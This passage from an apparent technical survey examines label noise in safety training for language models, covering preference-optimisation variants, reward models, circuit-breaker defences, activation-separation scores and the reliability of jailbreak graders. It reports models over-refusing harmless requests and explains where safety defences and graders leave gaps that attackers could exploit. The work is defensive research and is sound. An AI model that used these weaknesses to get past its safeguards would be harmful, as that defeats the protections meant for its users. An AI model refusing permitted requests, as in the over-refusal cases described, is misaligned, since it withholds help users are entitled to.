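Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, tried to solve this by discarding the chosen responses. They argue that people recognise bad responses more reliably than they produce or pick good ones, so the rejected responses should be the only human labels. Training a model merely to avoid them can damage its other abilities, and the one method of this kind in their comparison barely reduced harmfulness. Their own method, D2O, therefore has the model write K alternative responses y₁ to y_K itself and puts their average in place of the chosen response:

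−log σ( (β/K) Σ log[π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)] − α log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The constant α sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the rejected response. Averaging over 11 alternatives limits the effect of any single harmful one.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, on 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with one response pair per prompt. A reward model then scored how harmful its responses were, where lower scores mean less harm.

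| Training | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | −1.02 |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 |
| DPO with the model's own responses as "chosen" | −2.97 |
| D2O | −4.27 |
| D2O, with alternatives written without special instructions | 1.09 |

Replacing the human-chosen responses accounts for 1.95 points of the 3.25-point gap between ordinary DPO and D2O. This suggests that the chosen responses were a large part of the problem, though the runs with self-written responses also used about six times as many responses in total. Two people who rated responses to 200 prompts without knowing their source also found D2O's responses the least harmful.

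For the last row of the table, Duan and colleagues used a range of instructions, including moral ones, to generate the alternatives. Without these instructions, the model ended up almost as harmful as before training, so the instructions provided much of the guidance that the missing "chosen" labels would have given. The reward model that scored the results was also trained on SafeRLHF labels, and none of these tests involved an attack.

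D2O also needs rejected responses that are harmful, and Duan and colleagues say they did not study labeling errors among them. On HH-RLHF, where the filter classified 87% of rejected responses as safe, the method would mostly train a model away from harmless text.

### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

Researchers usually measure the effect of wrong labels by flipping a known share of the labels in a dataset, training a model on the result and testing it. The flips add to any errors already in the data, so a flip rate of 0% doesn't mean the labels are all correct.

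Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu ran such a test in October 2026 and reported it in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with labels flipped at random and three runs per setting. A reward model compared each trained model's responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50% means the two models' responses were equally good.

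| Win rate | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction at all, as would be expected from a method that adds noise to already noisy labels. Robust DPO, which received the true flip rate, recovered only part of the lost performance. Flipping the first 10% of labels did modest damage compared with an earlier result that Liang and colleagues cite, in which 10 percentage points more noise could cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

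The last two methods in the table try to find the flipped pairs instead of correcting for an average rate. Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues propose, gives each pair its own weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

A pair with weight w = 1 is treated as in ordinary DPO, one with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 is treated as if its label were reversed. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the pair weights and updating the model. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's ranking of the two responses clearly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO, an earlier method from 2026, instead estimates how likely each pair is to be correctly labeled, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

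Having only one label per pair limits how well any such method can work. Luo and colleagues prove that even if we knew the true preference margin d exactly, and considered a flip as likely as not beforehand, the best possible guess about whether an annotator's choice had been flipped would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 12% at a margin of 2 and 50% for evenly matched responses. Annotators sometimes pick the less preferred response themselves, and a single label can't distinguish that from a flip. Finding every flip requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs, and for a dataset of this size they would need to be about 10.

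In the language-model test, RW-DPO lowered the weight of 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the correct ones, which gives it a Youden's J of only about 0.2 as a detector of flips. PLC-DPO placed no more of its correction on flipped pairs than expected by chance, yet its average win rate was almost identical to RW-DPO's. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. Most of their advantage therefore probably doesn't come from finding the flips. It may come from training less hard on all doubtful pairs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees do not cover the settings they used for the language model.

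In their simulations on a simple linear model, where the true preferences are known, correcting for random label flips mostly restored the strength of the preferences. Robust DPO cut the relative error in the learned parameters from 0.63 to 0.41, but it did not improve their direction, which alone decides how the model ranks two responses. Ordinary DPO, robust DPO and RW-DPO were all about 22 degrees off, against 9 degrees with correct labels. When the flips depended on a feature of the pair, every method was 32 to 34 degrees off.

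Wang and colleagues tested the effect of randomly flipping 20% and 40% of the preference labels on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, using the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and a collection of summaries. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. With 40% of labels flipped in the helpfulness data, the Llama model's win rate fell from 85.4% to 69.8% under DPO, but only from 88.0% to 84.4% under robust DPO and from 90.8% to 85.6% under the exact-likelihood loss. Robust DPO did much better here than in Luo and colleagues' test. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, while Luo and colleagues gave robust DPO the true flip rate.

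### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues made label flips depend on the content of each pair. They used a random formula to assign each pair a flip probability based on features such as the length of the two responses, then reversed the labels of every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the formula to produce overall flip rates between 10% and 40%. Because whole regions of the data had reversed labels, a model could learn the wrong preference there as easily as the true one elsewhere.

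They trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cut ordinary DPO's win rate against the model before preference training from 87% to 34%, yet the DPO model still ranked 93.5% of unflipped test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's ranking accuracy from 68% to 52%, close to guessing, but its win rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Win rate and ranking accuracy evidently don't predict each other, and neither measures harm.

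The corrections designed for random flips worked less well here. On HH_Golden at 40% flips, robust DPO had a ranking accuracy of 57%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 59%. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, uses the exact-likelihood loss but estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its features. It kept 99% accuracy and a 79% win rate. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, also at 40% flips, it reached 79% accuracy and a 68.5% win rate, compared with 65% and 56% for DPO.

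These results somewhat overstate how well FA-DPO works, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method uses to estimate them, although they made the task harder by giving the method only the lengths. Real annotators' errors may depend on features that no one has thought to include, such as whether a response sounds polite while helping with something dangerous.

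Wang and colleagues suggest that a single assumed flip rate can handle this kind of noise if it is at least as high as the highest actual flip rate for any pair. But their theory requires every pair's actual rate to be below 50%. In Xu and colleagues' data, the rate is 100% for some kinds of pair, as it would be in a safety dataset for any type of refusal that annotators consistently misread.

### Flipped labels in safety data

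Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and trained Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on the result. DPO's win rate, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, fell markedly as the flip rate rose. The robust variants fell less but still deteriorated under heavy noise. The paper's own method, ShaPO, is designed to find parameters where small changes raise the preference loss only slightly. It held up best in a version that also learns from an outside reward model. However, that reward model was trained on unflipped PKU-SafeRLHF labels, so this version had access to much of the information the flips were meant to remove.

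Yang and colleagues treat a higher win rate as a sign of a safer model. They also report attack success rates, but those in their main tables come from models trained on the original labels. MD-Judge, a trained classifier, graded LLaMA-3-8B's responses on HarmBench as follows.

| Training on unflipped labels | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| DPO | 41% |
| Conservative DPO | 61% |
| Robust DPO | 6% |

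Flipped labels can't easily explain differences this large, because so few PKU-SafeRLHF pairs appear to be backwards. The gradient weights are a more plausible explanation. Conservative DPO stops widening the margin once it reaches a limit, ordinary DPO's gradient gradually shrinks as the margin grows, and robust DPO keeps widening the margin. The ASR falls in that order. If this explanation is right, robust DPO improved the result mainly by training harder in the direction of the labels rather than by correcting for noise. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of 0%, so these figures don't show whether the stronger training increased over-refusal.

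The four sets of experiments therefore provide much more evidence about general quality than about safety.

| Experiment | Kind of flip | Training data | Main outcome under flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Depends on the pair, 10–40% | General preferences | Ranking accuracy and win rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Random, 20% and 40% | Helpfulness and summaries | Win rate |
| Luo and colleagues | Random, 10–30% | General preferences | Win rate |
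| Yang and colleagues | Controlled flips, up to 40% | Safety preferences | Win rate, read as safety |

A win rate can hide a safety failure. Suppose flipped labels teach a model to answer one in 50 dangerous requests that it used to refuse. The win rate would change by at most two percentage points, about as much as it varied between runs in Luo and colleagues' test, but an attacker could reliably get answers to the requests the model no longer refuses.

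### Do reward models tolerate more noise?

Many developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual reward-model loss is also −log σ(m), where m is now the difference between the two responses' scores, so flipped labels distort it in the same way.

Some reward models nevertheless seem to withstand a lot of noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with random ones and tested the result on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Each score is the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly. The "easy" and "hard" columns cover all of RM-Bench's subjects, not just safety.

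| Labels replaced | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench safety | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.418 |
| 25% | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.430 |
| 50% | 0.878 | 0.826 | 0.886 | 0.346 |
| 75% | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.768 | 0.405 |
| 100% | 0.480 | 0.398 | 0.542 | 0.371 |

The RewardBench safety score fell by only 0.019 when half the labels were replaced with random ones. Replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of pairs, because a random draw from seven levels reverses a preference three times in seven, makes it a tie once in seven, and otherwise leaves the direction correct. Replacing 75% reverses about 32% of pairs, and a safety score of 0.815 on RM-Bench at that level is still impressive.

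Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels up or down by one level, and the RewardBench safety score was still 0.853 when they shifted every label. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so this mainly tests how much the recorded strength of preferences matters.

Part of the explanation is that these benchmarks measure only which response gets the higher score. Random flips shrink the gap between the scores but, according to Liang and colleagues' result, don't change the order as long as most labels are correct. Another part may be that Llama-3.1-8B, which was already instruction-tuned, could distinguish refusals from harmful answers before it was trained on these labels. The labels would then only need to determine which of the two should score higher, and even very noisy labels can do that.

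Easy test pairs may be a third reason, since telling a plain refusal from detailed instructions for a crime takes little skill. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half the labels, the score on RM-Bench's easy pairs rose slightly, while the score on the hard pairs fell from 0.418 to 0.346. That fits the explanation, but with 75% replaced, the easy score dropped sharply and the hard score recovered to 0.405. The hard scores were also all below 0.5, so the reward model did worse than guessing on these pairs even with the original labels.

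The published scores don't divide the safety pairs by difficulty, so they can't settle the question. A better test would compare clean and noisy reward models on safety pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as a full refusal and a response that opens with a refusal and then complies. It would also need several runs of each model, because the paper gives two RM-Bench safety scores for a reward model trained on the original labels, 0.907 and 0.873, and the gap between them is larger than some of the apparent effects of noise.

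Wang and colleagues gave their reward models a harder task, which was to pick the best of 20 responses that the same language model had written to a prompt. GPT-5 then compared each pick with the language model's default response. On the helpfulness data with 20% flips, a rate close to Afsharrad and colleagues' 50% condition, the win rate fell only from 80.0% to 78.3% with Llama-3.2-3B but from 63.4% to 55.5% with Qwen-3-1.7B. At 40% flips, the win rates were 69.7% and 43.9%, so the Qwen reward model's picks were worse than the default response. Choosing among similar responses is also closer to how a reward model is used to train a language model, which keeps producing new text and moves towards whatever scores highest.

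## What do contrastive defences learn when harmful and benign examples overlap?

A contrastive defence trains a model on a set of harmful texts and a set of benign ones, to change the internal activations that harmful text produces while preserving those for benign text. The defence learns about harm only from which set each text is in, so it can pick up any difference between the two. Where both sets contain nearly the same text, the likely result is over-refusal or a gap in the defence.

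### How circuit breakers work

The best-known contrastive defence is circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that produce the harmful answer, so in principle the defence doesn't depend on which attack was used.

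The circuit breaker set holds harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an "uncensored" model, one that doesn't refuse. The retain set holds ordinary conversations from UltraChat and prompts from XSTest, on which the model should behave as before. XSTest is therefore not a fair test of over-refusal for a model trained this way. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and repeats three steps.

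1. Both copies read a text from the circuit breaker set. The rerouting loss is L_s = max(0, cos(h, h₀)), where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation and h is the trained model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so reducing the loss turns the activation away from its original direction.
2. Both copies read a text from the retain set. The retain loss is L_r = ‖h − h₀‖, the distance the activation has moved.
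3. The program adjusts the model to reduce c_s L_s + c_r L_r. At step t of T, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T.

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so the rerouting weight fell from 10 to 5 while the retaining weight rose from 0 to 5. Once its activations point in an unfamiliar direction, the model can't continue the harmful answer and often produces meaningless text, which some graders misread.

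The ASR, averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Zou and colleagues also sent the models 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a log of real ChatGPT conversations, and counted garbled replies as refusals. The refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. Over-refusal is most likely near the boundary between harmful and benign requests, and most of the WildChat requests were probably far from it.

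Zou and colleagues got much of the same benefit from a simpler defence. They trained probes on the same two sets and stopped the model whenever a probe flagged its response. With the refusal rate on WildChat held at 6.2%, the better probe cut Llama's average ASR over four attacks and a test with no attack from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers did not try to fool the probe, so the comparison favours it. Still, a classifier that separates the two sets provides a good deal of the protection, and such classifiers often rely on wording.

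### The make-up of the two sets

The same words can appear in both sets even when every label is correct. A harmful request belongs in the retain set when a refusal follows it, because the model should keep refusing, and in the circuit breaker set when a harmful answer follows it. Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to the request as well as the answer, so the rerouting and retain losses would act on that request in opposite directions.

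"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" added refusals to Llama's retain set and harmful answers, with the requests removed, to the circuit breaker set. The paper says it removed the requests to reach the activations behind harmful answers in a model that would otherwise refuse, but this also reduces the overlap between the two sets. It then tested each addition by leaving it out.

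| Addition to the training data | Average ASR without it | Average ASR with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without their requests (circuit breaker set) | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Refusals (retain set) | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Removing the requests helped. Adding refusals to the retain set made the attack success rate about four times as high, but without them the model lost some of its general ability. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would have left the refusals out and missed that loss.

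Zou and colleagues also split the harmful data into six categories and trained a separate Llama model on each. Protection was strongest in the training category, and narrow categories such as cybercrime generalised less well to the others. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral. If annotators consistently label one kind of harm as benign, the circuit breaker set will contain no examples of it, and a model like Llama may have little protection against it.

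### A wrong label in each set

If an annotator marks a polite refusal "unsafe" because the request was harmful, and the refusal goes into the circuit breaker set, the rerouting loss trains the model away from the activations that produce that refusal. If the set also included an ordinary question about knives, the loss would make the model more likely to give garbled answers about cooking.

A harmful answer in the retain set causes the opposite problem, because the retain loss keeps its activations from changing and so protects the ability that the defence should disrupt. A developer could do this by accident on a large scale by filling the retain set with the "chosen" responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of which the filter described earlier classified as unsafe.

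A single labelling error probably has little effect, because training lasts only 150 steps with batches of 16 examples, and correctly labelled texts of the same kind will usually outweigh it. They can't outweigh it if annotators make the same mistake on a whole group of texts, or if the other set contains few similar texts. For example, ordinary conversations include many texts that would offset a mislabelled recipe, but very few that would offset a mislabelled lesson on fraud.

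A milder form of mislabelling is built into the method because each label describes a whole text, while the loss acts on individual tokens. A guide to making a weapon contains sentences about measuring and mixing that could come from a cookbook, and the rerouting loss treats them as harmful too. The model can still write such sentences elsewhere only because the retain set contains enough similar ones.

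### The same text in both sets

The account-recovery question from earlier, which 300 of 1,000 senders ask with harmful intent, could easily appear in both sets with the same answer. To see what happens, suppose that training could move this text's activation freely. Let R be the activation's original length. Turning it by an angle θ lowers the rerouting loss to cos θ, but the activation then lies at least R sin θ from where it started. The combined loss is at best

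c_s cos θ + c_r R sin θ

If c_s and c_r R are both 1, the loss is 1 at 0°, 1.41 at 45° and 1 at 90°, so intermediate angles have a higher loss than either extreme. With unequal weights, one extreme has a lower loss than the other, but the minimum is still at one end.

The defence therefore either leaves the text alone, which gives the 300 harmful senders their answer, or reroutes it completely, which gives the 700 legitimate senders a garbled reply. Extra copies of the text in one set multiply that set's weight, so the label the annotators used more often has an advantage. The outcome also depends on R and the schedule of weights, neither of which is related to harm.

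In real training, however, changing the weights for one text also changes the activations of similar texts. When two texts differ by a few words, the model can satisfy both losses by reacting strongly to those words. The model should learn this from a good minimal pair, but when the texts are two versions of a dual-use request, the same reaction gives attackers the kind of opening described earlier.

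### Defences that add boundary examples

The two losses in circuit breakers each compare a text's new activation with the same text's old one, so neither compares a harmful text with a benign one. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points this out and proposes a "triplet" loss. For harmful text, this loss moves the new activation away from the old one and towards a chosen target. For benign text, it keeps the new activation near the old one and away from a chosen negative example. Circuit breakers are a special case of this loss with some of its terms removed.

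*X-Boundary* (2025) examined harmless examples whose activations lie close to those of harmful ones. Models treated these examples as harmful without an explicit term to separate the two, so X-Boundary adds one. Against one multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary and circuit breakers tied for the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but X-Boundary's average over-refusal rate was 20.05% lower. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims about circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, and their WildChat test would not have revealed much of this over-refusal.

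A method that changes weights directly has a similar side effect. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score every weight by how much it contributes to harmful answers, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero, except those that matter most on a benign set. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under attack, but the models also refused more harmless requests for financial advice. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to how close such requests are to topics the model has learned to refuse. Their benign set may also have contributed. They had removed safety-related prompts from it, so it could do little to protect the weights that matter for harmless questions near the boundary.

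Boundary examples help a contrastive defence separate harmful questions from harmless ones that resemble them, but they can't help it separate the harmful and benign uses of a dual-use request. Both uses have the same text and therefore the same activation, so no loss can push them apart.

### Alignment as divergence estimation

Ordinary safety training also tends to separate harmful from harmless prompts, although this is not an explicit goal. To explain this, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that common alignment methods estimate the divergence between a distribution of good responses, D⁺, and one of bad responses, D⁻. A divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

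Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, restate the general loss as

L = −E₊[g(r)] + E₋[f*(g(r))], where r = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here E₊ and E₋ are averages over good and bad responses, r is the scaled log-ratio from DPO, f determines the divergence, f* is the convex conjugate of f, and g is an increasing function. The lowest possible value of L is minus the divergence between D⁺ and D⁻, so lowering the loss in training improves the estimate of how different the two distributions are. According to the 2025 paper's slides, DPO's relatives KTO and BCO estimate total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, respectively, and DPO estimates a divergence of its own.

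Total variation is the easiest distance to work with. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a random share e of the preference pairs is flipped, a share e of each distribution comes from the other, and the distance is multiplied by 1 − 2e. For example, flipping 20% of pairs leaves 60% of the original distance. The same factor limits robust DPO.

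Models learn to separate harmful from harmless prompts because of how the training data is structured. Haldar, Wang and colleagues describe what they call compliance–refusal data, in which the good response is an answer if the prompt is harmless and a refusal if it is harmful. A model can reliably assign high probability to the good response only if it can tell whether the prompt is harmful, so the training in effect includes a classification task. They found that such data separated prompts more strongly than standard preference data and made the models safer.

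Under the theory, inconsistent labels limit how far apart the good and bad responses to a dual-use prompt can be. If 30% of the copies of the account question are labelled harmful, the good responses to it are 70% answers and 30% refusals, and the bad ones are the reverse. The total variation distance for that prompt is then 0.4, however long training lasts. At 50% the distance is 0, and the model can't learn from the data whether to answer or refuse. A mislabelled prompt, by contrast, can have a large divergence in the wrong direction. The framework describes how well a model fits the labels, so it can't be used to identify wrong ones.

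### Cluster distance as a robustness score

If alignment separates prompts, the distance between the two clusters of activations might serve as a cheap measure of robustness. Haldar, Mei and colleagues measure it with the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(p q), which is 0 when two distributions p and q are identical and grows without limit as their overlap vanishes. They trained 22 versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different methods and published the distance next to two attack success rates. These are six of the versions:

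| Training | Distance | ASR, SALAD | ASR, attacked AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.77 | 78.9% | 37.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, Pearson χ² | 6.31 | 17.0% | 1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, Hellinger | 6.44 | 70.4% | 30.2% |
| Preference data, reverse KL | 14.34 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Preference data and reinforcement learning, reverse KL | 16.65 | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Preference data and reinforcement learning, total variation | 18.04 | 30.0% | 3.4% |

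The names after the commas are the divergences used. Over all 22 versions, the rank correlation between distance and ASR, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.76 on SALAD and −0.86 on AdvBench. This strong correlation supports the 2025 finding that separation goes with safety, but it comes from one starting model and one training dataset. Predictions for individual versions can also be badly wrong. For example, the second and third versions in the table have almost the same distance, but one has four times the ASR of the other on SALAD.

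Blanket refusal could explain part of that difference. A model that refuses everything has a low ASR even if it can't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. Haldar, Mei and colleagues report that reinforcement learning led to degenerate refusals in some models, one of which declined to discuss recycling. They don't report a refusal rate on harmless prompts for the versions in the table.

The summary score, "average robustness", also makes the relationship harder to judge. It is the mean of four results, including the cluster distance rescaled to run from 0 to 100, which shouldn't be part of the score because it still needs validating against robustness. The version in the last row scores 81.1, slightly above the 80.6 of the version trained on preference data with reverse KL. Without the distance, the first score falls to about 74.7 and the second rises to about 82.1, which reverses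 the order.

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing and diagnosing models, compares different models instead of versions of one. Zhang and colleagues trace Mistral-Small-24B's failures to a separation score of only 1.89 and conclude that its harmful and safe activations overlap heavily. But they also blame an extreme separation of 2,998.57 for Gemma-3-27B's weak results, including 39.87% on MedHallu, a test of medical hallucination. If both low and high separation can explain failure, the theory needs a healthy range, and they don't give one.

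A more basic problem with the comparison is that the score measures only the distance between the centres of the two clusters, while overlap also depends on their spread. Doubling every activation in a model would double the score and leave the overlap unchanged. Activation sizes differ between models, so the large gap between Mistral's score and Gemma's may be mostly due to scale.

The behavioural evidence for Mistral is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues cite its score of 26.74% on the safety benchmark Flames as a poor result. They call the score an attack success rate, but most of their other results are safety rates. 26.74% would be very low for a safety rate but not especially high for an attack success rate. The evidence that low separation leads to systematic failure is therefore weak, though the claim may be true.

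### Separation without refusal

The strongest evidence against using separation as a robustness score comes from models that don't refuse. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell harmful from benign prompts in aligned models and in their base models, which had no safety training.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words only | 0.834–0.846 |
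| Activations of three never-aligned base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Activations of their aligned versions | 0.946–0.976 |

Most of the separation between harmful and benign examples existed before alignment, and much of it could be obtained from the wording. Alignment reduced the share of harmful–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order from 6–9% to 2–5%. But the base models are probably still far less robust than the aligned ones.

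Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned six aligned models on a small amount of harmful data, after which the models refused almost nothing. Probes trained on the original models still reached AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995 on the fine-tuned ones. With their original cutoffs, however, the probes classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests.

The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful prompts score between 8 and 10, benign prompts between 1 and 3, and the cutoff is 5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 6, the AUROC is still 1, but no harmful prompt reaches the cutoff. Similarly, information about harm may still be present inside the model but no longer trigger a refusal. Lee and colleagues restored refusal by copying activations from the original model into the damaged one, provided the layer was deep enough.

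These results don't directly contradict the correlation that Haldar, Mei and colleagues found, because AUROC and cluster distance measure different things. Before alignment, Qwen2.5-7B has a Bhattacharyya distance of 2.48, which for two bell-shaped clusters of equal spread corresponds to an AUROC above 0.999. Training that raises the distance to 18 widens the gap between clusters that a classifier could already separate almost perfectly. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how alignment can greatly increase the distance and barely change the AUROC.

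The separation between harmful and benign prompts also depends on where it is measured. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. In the deeper layers, harmful and benign prompts were much further apart just before the answer than just before the reasoning. But even though a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed strong separation before the answer, only 53% of its answers to StrongREJECT's harmful requests were safe.

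Orgad and colleagues' pruned models show the reverse pattern. They still recognised harmful requests and could explain the risks, but had largely lost the ability to carry out the requests. In models without safety training, pruning could not remove harmful answers without a matching loss of general ability. In one series of checkpoints, the weights behind harmful answers became easier to isolate as alignment training progressed, especially after preference training. Alignment thus seems to change how a model produces harmful answers and how it uses information about harm, much of which it already had. A score based on prompts mainly measures the model's information about harm.

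Wrong labels also affect the score. If a random share e of the labels in each class is wrong, a true AUROC of A is measured as ½ + (1 − 2e)(A − ½). An AUROC of 0.95 could therefore mean imperfect separation with correct labels, or perfect separation with 5% of the labels in each class wrong. Systematic errors are worse, because a model trained and tested on the same mistakes can score well by reproducing them.

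A separation score is most useful for comparing versions of one model on the same prompts, at the same layer and position. A sudden fall between two versions is a good reason to test the newer one for lost refusals. A steady score is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since Lee and colleagues' damaged models often kept a high AUROC. The developer still needs to attack the model and check its responses before making a claim about robustness, and to test it on harmless requests near the boundary before making one about over-refusal.

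*RAS* (2026) proposes a score for this narrower purpose. It summarises a model's activations on a fixed set of prompts and calibrates the result against the attack success rates of reference models. It does not measure over-refusal, which is left to tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench. Calibration makes the score easier to interpret, but it also carries over any consistent mistake by the grader used to measure those success rates.

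## How much does the attack success rate depend on the grader?

The same set of responses can have an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% with one grader and 53% with another. Gaps this wide mostly involve small models that nobody had tested as graders. But the ASRs from capable graders still differ by a factor of about two, and the choice of grader can move an attack from first place to last.

### Kinds of grader and how researchers check them

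The simplest grader is a keyword rule, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The rule takes little compute and always scores the same response the same way. It doesn't check whether the response answers the request, so gibberish counts as a success.

Moderation classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are trained to flag harmful text. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that harmful text isn't the same as a successful attack. A response can be abusive without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can use neutral language. The classifier released with HarmBench has the narrower task of predicting whether a response does what the request asked, given both texts.

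Most other graders are general language models with written instructions. Some instructions ask for a single verdict. StrongREJECT, which is a grading method as well as a list of harmful requests, asks whether the response is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s (specificity) and c (convincingness) run from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and an answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625. JADES, a newer method, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one.

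Researchers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels, and check the human labels by comparing annotators with each other. Mu compared six graders with human labels on two sets of responses. One set has 400 responses, each labelled by three people. The other has 330 responses, from which its creators had removed all refusals. JADES was the most accurate on both, at 92.3% and 95.2%, and StrongREJECT came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. Each set comes from a team that also built one of the six graders, but JADES led even on the set that its own team didn't create.

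Accuracy alone can make a grader look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set are successful attacks, so a grader that labeled every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench grader was right on 85.5% of responses, with a precision of 64.7%. These figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses as successful attacks, and that about 30 of those were not.

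### One set of responses, five success rates

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a small single-author study, Gao (2026) tested four graders on 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set, each labelled by three people. One grader was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were small language models, which Gao asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each response complied with the harmful request.

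The ASRs can be calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports. Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 responses with a recall of 0.174, so there were about 47/0.174 = 270 harmful responses. The results for the other two prompted models imply almost exactly the same total. Qwen2.5-7B's precision was 0.940, so it flagged 47/0.940 = 50 of the 596 responses, an ASR of 8%.

| Labels from | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Youden's J | ASR |
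|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 270 | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 0.05 | 3% |

The classifier flagged too much and the two Qwen models missed harm, which fits Gao's conclusion that classifiers and prompted models fail in opposite ways. Phi-3.5-mini, also a prompted model, is an exception. It made both errors, and its precision (0.81) was slightly lower than the classifier's (0.835). The classifier also had an advantage, because Mazeika and colleagues built this set to validate it.

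Gao's study shows how easily someone could choose an unsuitable grader without noticing. Qwen2.5-7B is right 94% of the time when it flags a response, so a researcher who read only the flagged responses would find few errors. The study doesn't show that prompted graders are bad in general, because Gao used one short prompt, did not tune it, and acknowledges that the wording may explain part of the low recall.

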